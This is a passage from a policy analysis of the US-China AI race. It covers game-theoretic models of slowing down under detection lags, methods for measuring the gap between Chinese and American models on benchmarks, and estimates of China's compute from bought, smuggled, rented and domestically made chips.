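One-sided monitoring therefore makes the race safer when the leader does it and can make it more dangerous when a close follower does. Since most estimates put the United States ahead, the example supports what Hannas and Chang asked for. It also gives a leader reason to be careful about telling a close and hostile follower how small the gap is. But a very hostile follower may be dangerous even when it is far behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not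 very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

### How long a detection lag pacing can survive

When two developers have both slowed down, each needs to know quickly if the other changes speed, which is different from knowing how capable the other is. The detection lag is the time between a rival's change of speed and others learning of it.

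The earlier model of two firms keeping pace with a safety threshold assumed no lag. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep each new system internal for a fixed period, the lag, before releasing it. Until the release, the rival can't see the system, and the system neither earns money nor creates danger. A firm that secretly starts racing can therefore build a lead before its rival responds. If the threshold rises at half of full speed, that firm gains half a unit of lead for each unit of lag, and it keeps the lead even after the rival starts racing too.

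The numbers from the previous section show how much lag is too much. A firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 with its own progress and falls at a rate of 0.3 with its rival's. The threshold rises at 0.5, the discount rate is 0.3, and the hazard above the threshold is 0.15. All values are in multiples of a firm's current profit.

1. If both firms keep pacing, profit grows at 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. Pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5.
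2. While a cheater races and its rival still paces, the value of its future profit shrinks at only 0.10 per unit of time. That is the discount rate plus the hazard (0.45), plus the damage from the rival's slow progress (0.15), minus the cheater's own growth (0.5). Over a lag of L, this period contributes 10 × (1 − e^(−0.1L)).
3. Once the rival notices, both race and the rate rises to 0.25. Including the lead that the cheater has built up, this period contributes 4e^(−0.1L).

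With a lag of L, cheating is therefore worth 10 − 6e^(−0.1L) in total. With no lag it is worth 4, the same as when both firms race from the start, so neither firm cheats. With a lag of 1 it is worth about 4.6, which is still less than pacing. With a lag of 2 it is worth about 5.1, which is more than pacing, so the agreement fails. Cheating and pacing are worth the same at a lag of about 1.8.

The same calculation for other hazards gives very different limits:

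| Hazard above the threshold | Chance of disaster per unit of time | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9.5% | 0 |
| 0.12 | 11% | 0.7 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 18% | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 22% | any lag |

These units are illustrative. If one unit were a year, a hazard of 0.15 would allow a lag of about 22 months, but nobody has estimated the profit rates for real AI companies. The pattern matters more than the figures. A high hazard puts a cheater's own profits at such risk that it has little reason to cheat, so slow monitoring is enough. Cheating becomes more tempting as the hazard falls, until only almost immediate detection can deter it.

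Monitoring must therefore be fastest where the shared danger looks smallest, but governments and companies are least likely to pay for intrusive monitoring while the danger still looks remote. In this example, no detection speed makes pacing stable if the rival thinks the hazard is below 0.10, however worried the other side is.

Faster safety research relaxes the requirement, so it can partly make up for poor monitoring. If the threshold rises at 0.8 of full speed instead of 0.5, the firms can keep pacing even at a hazard of 0.06, with a lag of up to 2.7.

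Fast detection doesn't guarantee that anyone slows down. Fudenberg and Koh find that joint racing remains an equilibrium at every detection lag, so two firms that expect each other to race will keep racing. Short lags only let firms that are already pacing continue.

### When each side doubts that the other would ever stop

A rival may also be unwilling to slow down under any circumstances. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study this problem with a simpler model in which two firms develop a technology at full speed until they stop for good. Only development creates danger, so the danger ends when both have stopped. News that a firm has stopped reaches its rival after a random lag.

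The main example uses a very high hazard of 1, so an endless race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. Measured in multiples of a firm's current profit, stopping together immediately is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.74.

Suppose both firms know that the other is rational and would stop on learning that its rival had. It is then worth stopping first if the news will reach the rival soon enough, which with these numbers means an average lag shorter than 15 units of time. If the lag is longer, each firm may keep racing forever because it expects the other to, since disaster will probably strike before the rival hears about a stop. Both firms can still stop at once if each expects the other to, but nothing guarantees that they will.

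When news arrives faster than that, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. Each would still prefer to stop second, so they may delay stopping. If detection is fast enough, the expected delay is at most roughly proportional to the detection lag, because a firm that outlasts its rival gains only the progress it makes before learning that the rival has stopped.

The problem is much harder when each firm doubts that its rival is rational. Suppose each thinks the chance is only about one in 12, and that otherwise the rival is what Fudenberg and Koh call a "crazy type", which never stops. The firms might still stop in either of two ways. They could stop together at an agreed moment, but each would be tempted to keep going until it had proof that the other had stopped. Or one could stop first and hope that the other follows.

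In either case, the expected loss from stopping when the rival never will is 0.40. The gain if the rival turns out to be rational must exceed that loss. The table shows the expected gains, which already account for the one in 12 chance.

| Average detection lag | Gain from stopping together instead of waiting for proof | Gain from stopping first instead of racing on |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
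| 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

At a detection lag of 4, the firms can stop together, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would take so long that each does better to take the chance. At a lag of 1, proof arrives soon enough that each firm prefers to wait for it, so an agreement to stop together fails. But detection is still too slow for either firm to risk stopping first, and both race until disaster. At a lag of 0.5, a firm can stop first because a rational rival will follow almost immediately. At this level of trust, shortening the lag below about 2.3 prevents early stopping, and shortening it below about 0.56 makes early stopping possible again.

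For lags at which stopping together takes less trust than stopping first, Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three zones:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- With medium trust, rational firms may stop immediately or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other.
- With high trust, stopping first pays whenever the rival is likely to hold out, and there is an upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever.

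When detection is faster, the medium zone can disappear, as it does at lags of 1 and 0.5 in the example. In the high zone, the upper limit on the chance of an endless race between two rational firms is weak near the zone's edge. With a one in 12 chance that the rival is rational, the limit is about 90 percent at a lag of 0.5 and about 30 percent even with instant detection. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 5 percent, no detection speed prevents the race.

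These results depend on the assumption that stopping is permanent, but a real AI company can resume after a pause. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of resuming could support earlier stopping in some cases and longer races in others, but they haven't finished that analysis. They also note that if existing systems remained dangerous after development ended, firms would have a reason to stop only if the hazard kept rising with further progress, not if it were high but constant.

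### Seeing the rival and letting the rival see

In the table, the gain from stopping together shrinks when a firm can see its rival sooner, because the firm loses less by waiting for proof. The gain from stopping first grows when the rival can see the firm sooner. A country ready to stop first therefore benefits more from making its own halt easy to verify than from improving its intelligence about the other side.

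In the pacing model, it helps if each country can quickly detect that the other has sped up. If the United States can detect this quickly, China has less reason to speed up. If China can, the United States has less reason to cheat, and China can trust it to keep pacing. An intelligence centre of the kind Hannas and Chang wanted would improve only the American view of China. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten China's lag in detecting American progress by letting outside evaluators report on internal progress before release.

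Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information about capability can be hazardous, above all when two hostile rivals discover that they are nearly level. A report that a rival has stopped training new systems need not reveal how good its best system is. Two governments could in principle share useful facts about speed without revealing how close they are, although some ways of checking speed, such as testing internal models, would reveal both.

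A leader can also share some of the technology itself with its rival. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supports a similar exchange under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology.

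Paying the laggard to stay out of the race may not work, because the leader can stop paying once the laggard has no hope of catching up. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Sharing discoveries instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager find that, for the same reason, the bargain can survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

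When the rewards of being ahead are high, the two sides can use this bargain to avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is very far behind can't credibly threaten to race, so the leader needn't offer it anything. A laggard that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up the race.

Beneficial uses are also harder to separate from dangerous ones in AI than in nuclear technology. A training method that improves a medical system may improve a dangerous one just as much, so the leader may find few discoveries that are both valuable to the laggard and safe to share. Each side would need at least a rough measure of the gap between them to judge whether such a bargain was possible.

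## Measuring the gap between released models

The difference between the models each side has released is the part of the gap that outsiders can measure best. Evaluators score the models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and work out how long ago the leader's models first did as well as the follower's best model does now. For the United States and China, estimates made in 2026 ranged from just over one month to ten months.

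Many of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the parameters. In 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and the best closed models were American, so the comparison is a reasonable substitute for one between the two countries, though it leaves out closed Chinese models.

### From a score to a number of months

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released on 1 December 2025, scores 144.6. There are two ways to turn that score into a lag.

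One way to measure the gap is to find the first American model that scored as well as DeepSeek-V3.2. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 and came out on 16 April 2025, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was about seven and a half months behind. The other way is to divide the difference in scores by the frontier's yearly rise. Gemini 3 Pro, the best American model in early December 2025, was 9.4 points ahead. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that lead is equivalent to eight months.

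The two methods don't always agree so well. Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months in the first months of 2026. It measured the lag in months by looking at when closed models had reached the same level. Dividing the 8 points by a frontier growth rate of 14 points a year gives 6.9 months instead, and a rate of 15 points a year gives 6.4 months.

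This happens when the leader has just made a large jump. Suppose the leader reaches 150 points in January and 158 in May, and the follower reaches 150 in May. The follower reached 150 four months after the leader, but in that time the leader gained 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at the frontier's usual speed. The first method measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's level, while the second is closer to how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level at that usual speed.

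The choice of index can matter more than the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) used several methods to estimate how far Kimi K3 trailed American models just after its release in July. On the ECI, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months when measured against the nearest American models and 6.1 months when measured with trend lines. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, the corresponding gaps were 1.2 to 1.6 months and 2.9 months. Tests of agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) and short coding problems make up 58 percent of that index, so scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability.

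The figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. Kimi K3's ECI score was a preliminary estimate of 155.5, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. At 14 points a year, that interval alone spans almost four months of progress.

The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. A follower's lag grows by a month every month until the follower releases a better model. Evaluators tend to measure just after a strong Chinese release, when the lag is smallest. Rankings also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 was third on Artificial Analysis' list in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

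### Why a gap in percent is different

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 percent in October 2026, down from 9 percent in May. The figure comes from LiveBench, a public ranking of language models, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. Converting the gap into months would require knowing when an American model first scored 81.1.

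A percentage gap can shrink while the lag in months grows, because scores bunch together near the top of a test. If the leader's odds of solving a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) grow tenfold every year, and the leader solves 60 percent of the tasks while the follower solves 50 percent, the follower's score is 17 percent below the leader's. The leader was at the follower's level 2.1 months earlier.

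Thirteen months later, the leader solves 95 percent and the follower 90 percent. The gap has fallen to 5 percentage points, but the lag has grown to 3.9 months.

Percentages also differ from one set of tests to another, so the three figures below should not be read as a trend. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, just after the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* used Artificial Analysis' tests to put Anthropic's Fable 5 about 17 percent ahead of GLM-5.2 that month. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had found a gap of 2.7 percent in March.

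### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It ran DeepSeek's model on its own cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the model was working properly. For multi-step tasks, CAISI gave every model the same supporting software and the same budget of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

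The nine benchmarks covered five domains:

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (private) | 44% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 79% |
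| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% |

CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. It estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together by finding the values that best fit all the results. A plain average would instead count a point on an easy test the same as a point on a hard one. In CAISI's version, a model's chance of solving a task depends only on its ability minus the task's difficulty. The chance is 50 percent when the two are equal, and each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

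DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time. If DeepSeek's model solves an easier task 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99.6 percent. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 43 percentage points on the first task and fewer than five on the second, which is why the mathematics tests show so little of the difference between the models.

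CAISI used results from 16 benchmarks to plot the ability of 35 models against their release dates, and drew a trend line through each country's best models. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released roughly eight months earlier.

The statistical error in DeepSeek's score is 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier gained some 460 points in eight months, so 28 points equals only about half a month of progress. But that margin covers only chance variation on these particular tests, and a different choice of tests could change the result by much more. CAISI gave each domain equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2 counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. It also had to estimate DeepSeek's cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks.

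Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. The gap may have fallen from eight months to six partly because the July assessment no longer included ARC-AGI-2, a test on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly.

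### Whether to trust private tests

DeepSeek's technical report gave a smaller figure, putting V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). CAISI calculated that the benchmark scores DeepSeek chose to publish would put V4 level with American models only about two months old.

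The measured gap in software engineering can depend heavily on the choice of test. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.5 times those of DeepSeek's model on SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems are public, and 4.5 times on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. Leakage of the public problems into training data may not explain the whole difference, because the tests also measure different skills. SWE-Bench Verified tests fixing reported faults, while PortBench tests translating programs into other languages.

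Outsiders can't rerun PortBench or check its tasks and scoring for mistakes, so they have to trust CAISI, which is part of a government with an interest in the result. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap while CAISI's chart showed a widening one.

Some tests are kept private because developers can train on questions they have seen, or on very similar ones, and a published test then measures preparation as well as ability. Before GLM-5.2 came out, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times.

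His result makes it less likely that CAISI's eight-month figure came from a biased choice of tests. So does the fact that a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, runs ARC-AGI-2. The objection to PortBench still applies, but CAISI could answer much of it by letting independent experts inspect the tasks or publishing them once it stops using them.

### Comparing the published estimates

Several widely repeated figures are narrower than they sound. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, explains that this estimate came from 70 tests of specific cybersecurity skills, and that the gap was somewhat longer on simulated attacks against whole networks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is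 Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presented the same figures as a gap in AI generally.

In November, Tom's Hardware cited a "six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence" between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The figure appears to come from Epoch AI's most recent estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers only cybersecurity.

The claim that the gap could grow to nine months comes from the same Tom's Hardware article. It cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and argues that the gap would widen if Chinese companies lost access to rented chips and could no longer learn as much from American models. Both causes are plausible, and the article cites reports that Z.ai had delayed releases for lack of chips. But the nine-month figure is a projection that depends on those conditions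 and isn't based on any test.

The table lists the main estimates in order of date.

| Estimate | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, China | Since 2023 | When American models reached the same ECI score | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | Own technical report on V4 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks, two of them not public | About 8 months |
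| Epoch AI, open-weight models | January to May 2026 | When closed models reached the same ECI score | 4 months on average |
| Tveit Ihle | Before mid-June 2026 | Public and private tests compared | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Benchmarks in four domains | About 6 months, or 4 in cybersecurity |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | 70 cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 months |
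| Artificial Analysis, converted by scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3's score on the Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 2.9 months |
| ECI, estimated by scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3's preliminary score | 4.4 to 6.1 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Difference in LiveBench scores | 3 percent |
| Barry | By November 2026 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Projection | Up to 9 months |

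Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different abilities. Within days of its release, Kimi K3 topped a well-known coding leaderboard and ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far below the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on about 20.

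The gap between two models can vary widely by ability. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test (93 to 92 percent) but far lower on a cybersecurity test (40 to 74 percent). A single number for the whole gap averages differences this large, so it depends on how much weight each ability gets.

The estimates are also less independent than they look. In April, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations put the American lead at seven months, which matches Epoch AI's average and may have been taken from it. The estimates by CAISI and UK AISI of GLM-5.2's cybersecurity skills are better evidence, because each organisation ran tests and both found Opus 4.6 to be the closest match.

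### What biases the figures

Training towards well-known tests raises scores more than it raises ability. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard practice at many companies, which buy training data for the benchmarks where they trail. If every developer did it equally, the gap in scores would hardly change. Tveit Ihle's comparison suggests that Chinese developers benefit more from it, so public tests probably make the gap look smaller than it is.

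Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may have a similar effect. The blogger thezvi argues in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that distilled models do well on benchmarks and common tasks but worse on unusual ones, so their scores understate the gap. He believes that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 heavily from Anthropic's Claude, though he infers this and has no proof. The results on private tests fit his argument, but training towards public tests could equally explain them.

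The recent Chinese gains also appear to go beyond test scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

Unequal effort in testing can make the measured gap larger or smaller. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics when CAISI did not use Z.ai's own instructions to the model, so a less careful evaluator would have found a larger gap. In its ability tests, CAISI also used versions of the American models without some of their safeguards, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, but members of the public who test the normal versions may find a smaller gap in cybersecurity.

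The token budget used in testing also affects the measured gap. A fixed limit puts a model that needs more tokens to solve a problem at a greater disadvantage, while an unlimited budget hides how much computing power the model needs. scaling01 thinks that Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than its American rivals and that the usual indexes therefore understate the American lead. Efficiency is part of the gap for a government worried about how many copies of a model a rival could run at once.

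Changes to an index can look like changes in the gap. In August 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' index and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In November, Tom's Hardware gave scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, and 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which increased the difference from 3 points to 18.

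Between August and November, Artificial Analysis changed its tests, adding some on which Chinese models did poorly, and American companies released stronger models. These are a more likely explanation for the 13-point shift than a decline in the best Chinese model. Separating their effects would require scoring the August models again on the November version of the index. Tracking the gap over time requires the same rescoring whenever an index changes.

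### What range to report

A reasonable estimate for mid-2026 is that the best released Chinese models were about four to eight months behind the best released American ones in general ability. The low end is Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models, and the high end is CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 was six months. The lag was one to three months on Artificial Analysis' index, which is better evidence of everyday usefulness than of general ability. The lag of eight to ten months on private tests is a reason to take the upper end of the range seriously, though those tests covered models older than GLM-5.2.

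The lag may have moved towards the upper end of the range by November, since American companies had released stronger models. However, the only new measurement in months covered cybersecurity. Anyone citing the range should give its date, the abilities tested and the share of tests that were private. The range excludes models that either side had built but not released.

The width of the range matters for setting a pace. If the United States wanted to stay two months ahead, it would have two extra months for safety work at the low end of the range and six at the high end.

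## Estimating what a rival has not released and where it is heading

Benchmarks compare the models that both sides have released, but developers usually have newer ones in house. A leader deciding how fast to go needs to know how far its unreleased models are ahead of its rival's. It can't test the rival's unreleased models, so it has to correct the gap measured by benchmarks and look for indirect signs of what the rival is building.

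### Correcting for models that developers hold back

The holding time is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. The internal lead is the leader's lead in finished models, whether or not they are public. It equals the release gap plus the leader's holding time minus the rival's.

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May. A Chinese company finishes an equally good one in October and releases it in November. The releases are six months apart, but the American company finished nine months earlier. If the release dates were the same but the American company had held its model for one month and the Chinese company had held its own for four, they would have finished only three months apart, in April and July.

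Not knowing how long each side holds its models before release adds as much uncertainty as the choice of benchmark. In mid-2026 the best released Chinese models were about four to eight months behind. If each side might hold its models for one to four months, the internal lead could be anywhere from one to 11 months.

A change in how long companies hold models before release can also look like a change in development speed. If American companies add two months of testing before each release, the release gap shrinks by two months, even though both sides are developing models as fast as before.

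The public evidence on holding times is too thin to give a typical figure in months for either country. The Washington Post reported that American officials delayed the newest models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, which suggests that the release gap slightly understated the American lead at the time. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), Recorded Future judges that Chinese regulation probably delays release, but only for products meant for the public, so a laboratory can keep advancing in the meantime. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it lacked chips. Washington could ask American companies when they finished their models, but for China it has to rely on other indicators.

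### How much computing power China has

Developers need computing power, or compute, to train models and to run them for users. A country's stock of AI chips therefore limits what it can build out of public view. Analysts usually measure that stock in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 8-bit arithmetic.

In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that the chips Chinese companies owned or could rent totaled 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

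| Source | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from what China's models need for training and use, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is reassuring, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

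The world total was about 20 million. If the United States could use all the compute that China did not have, it would have about six times as much as China, or between three and ten times as much across ChinaTalk's range. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data and finds that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about seven to one. This counts chips by location, so China's share leaves out what Chinese companies rent abroad. A ratio of six or seven to one is better supported than 80,000 Hours' figure of roughly 16 to one, which would require a much smaller Chinese total or a narrower definition of it.

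Chinese official statistics are harder to use. According to Trivium China (2026), Inner Mongolia has 277 exaflops of AI compute (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), about 17 percent of the national total, which implies a total of about 1,600 exaflops. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials count 16-bit operations, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk finds inside China, but only about 800,000 if they count 8-bit operations.

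National totals also don't show how much compute any one developer has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about 60 percent of ChinaTalk's figure for all of China, and that it used roughly half of them for research and training. China's chips are spread across several large companies and start-ups, so its best lab is probably further behind OpenAI in compute than the national ratio suggests.

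Compute is a poor substitute for testing models. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, but tests show a gap of six and a half months. Chip counts also go out of date quickly because new capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. They also contain mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a correction of around 1 million H100-equivalents to the world total, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all the chips China had made itself.

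### Bought, smuggled and rented chips

Legal chip purchases are the easiest part to count because Nvidia and AMD publish regular accounts. But converting them to H100-equivalents can mislead. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because their peak speed is low. The H20 has fast memory, though, and is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models, so China may be able to serve more users, or run more copies of a model, than its total suggests.

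To assess Chinese-made chips, analysts use company reports and share prospectuses. These list rated speeds, but ChinaTalk doubts that the chips always reach them. Output is easier to forecast than quality. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main constraint is fast memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

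A change in American policy could make such forecasts wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

Smuggling leaves traces in trade records and court cases. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from allegations in indictments and news reports, which cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, then combines the result with an estimate of sales on China's grey market. The resulting estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share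 of smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI assumes is between 10 and 80 percent.

This evidence can arrive a year late. Prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 through a scheme run by employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, but the case became public only in 2026. When it did, ChinaTalk raised its estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The published estimates also share assumptions. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk built its figure on that estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the method, so their rough agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

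Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. They are outside China, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, so Chinese customs records and satellite images of China don't reveal them. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says Chinese companies could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the maximum possible, and equals almost half of the world's AI compute.

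According to ChinaTalk, distance probably prevents Chinese developers from using chips rented abroad for large training runs. But 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with training data on hard drives in their suitcases, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. The method would work for a larger cluster, although this one was small by frontier standards. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so Washington could learn a good deal about Chinese rentals by requiring these companies to report their customers.

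### Buildings and power seen from above

Satellite images can give months of warning because they show a data centre being built before anyone switches on its chips. Analysts identify the cooling equipment, estimate how much heat it can remove, and infer how much power the chips can use. They then assume a type of chip to convert that power into compute.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies this method, together with company disclosures, to a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. It estimates 170 megawatts of power for computing and 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. In an image from August 2026, Epoch AI found coloured smears on some of the cooling fans, a sign that they were turning and that the building was in use. At Bayin Ulanqab, another site in the region, one building had all its chillers but an unfinished roof.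 Based on how long earlier buildings had taken, Epoch AI expected it to be running by the end of 2026.

The conversion from power to compute is a weak point. Horinger's figures work out at about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.1 from Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI. An analyst who assumed that Horinger's chips were as efficient as OpenAI's would estimate its compute at about 150,000 H100-equivalents, almost twice the actual estimate.

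Images also can't show who uses a site or why. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that the chips there are "possibly" ByteDance's. According to unnamed people cited by TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to serve users, and has no present plans to train models on them. Someone who saw only the building might think it was meant for a huge training run.

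China's capacity lies somewhere between what its known sites provide and what its announced sites suggest. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound and leaves Chinese plans off its chart of future capacity because it lacks information. In Inner Mongolia, projects in operation account for 7.46 percent of planned investment, according to Trivium China. National electricity figures don't help much, because China has so much spare power that a large AI programme would hardly show up in them.

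### Tenders, money and people

Procurement notices can show who is buying equipment, and sometimes how many chips, before delivery. ChinaTalk used tender documents to help estimate how much compute Chinese companies rent. But tenders cover public buyers better than private ones, and a buyer may cancel an order or receive different equipment. The state can also buy sensitive equipment without publishing a tender.

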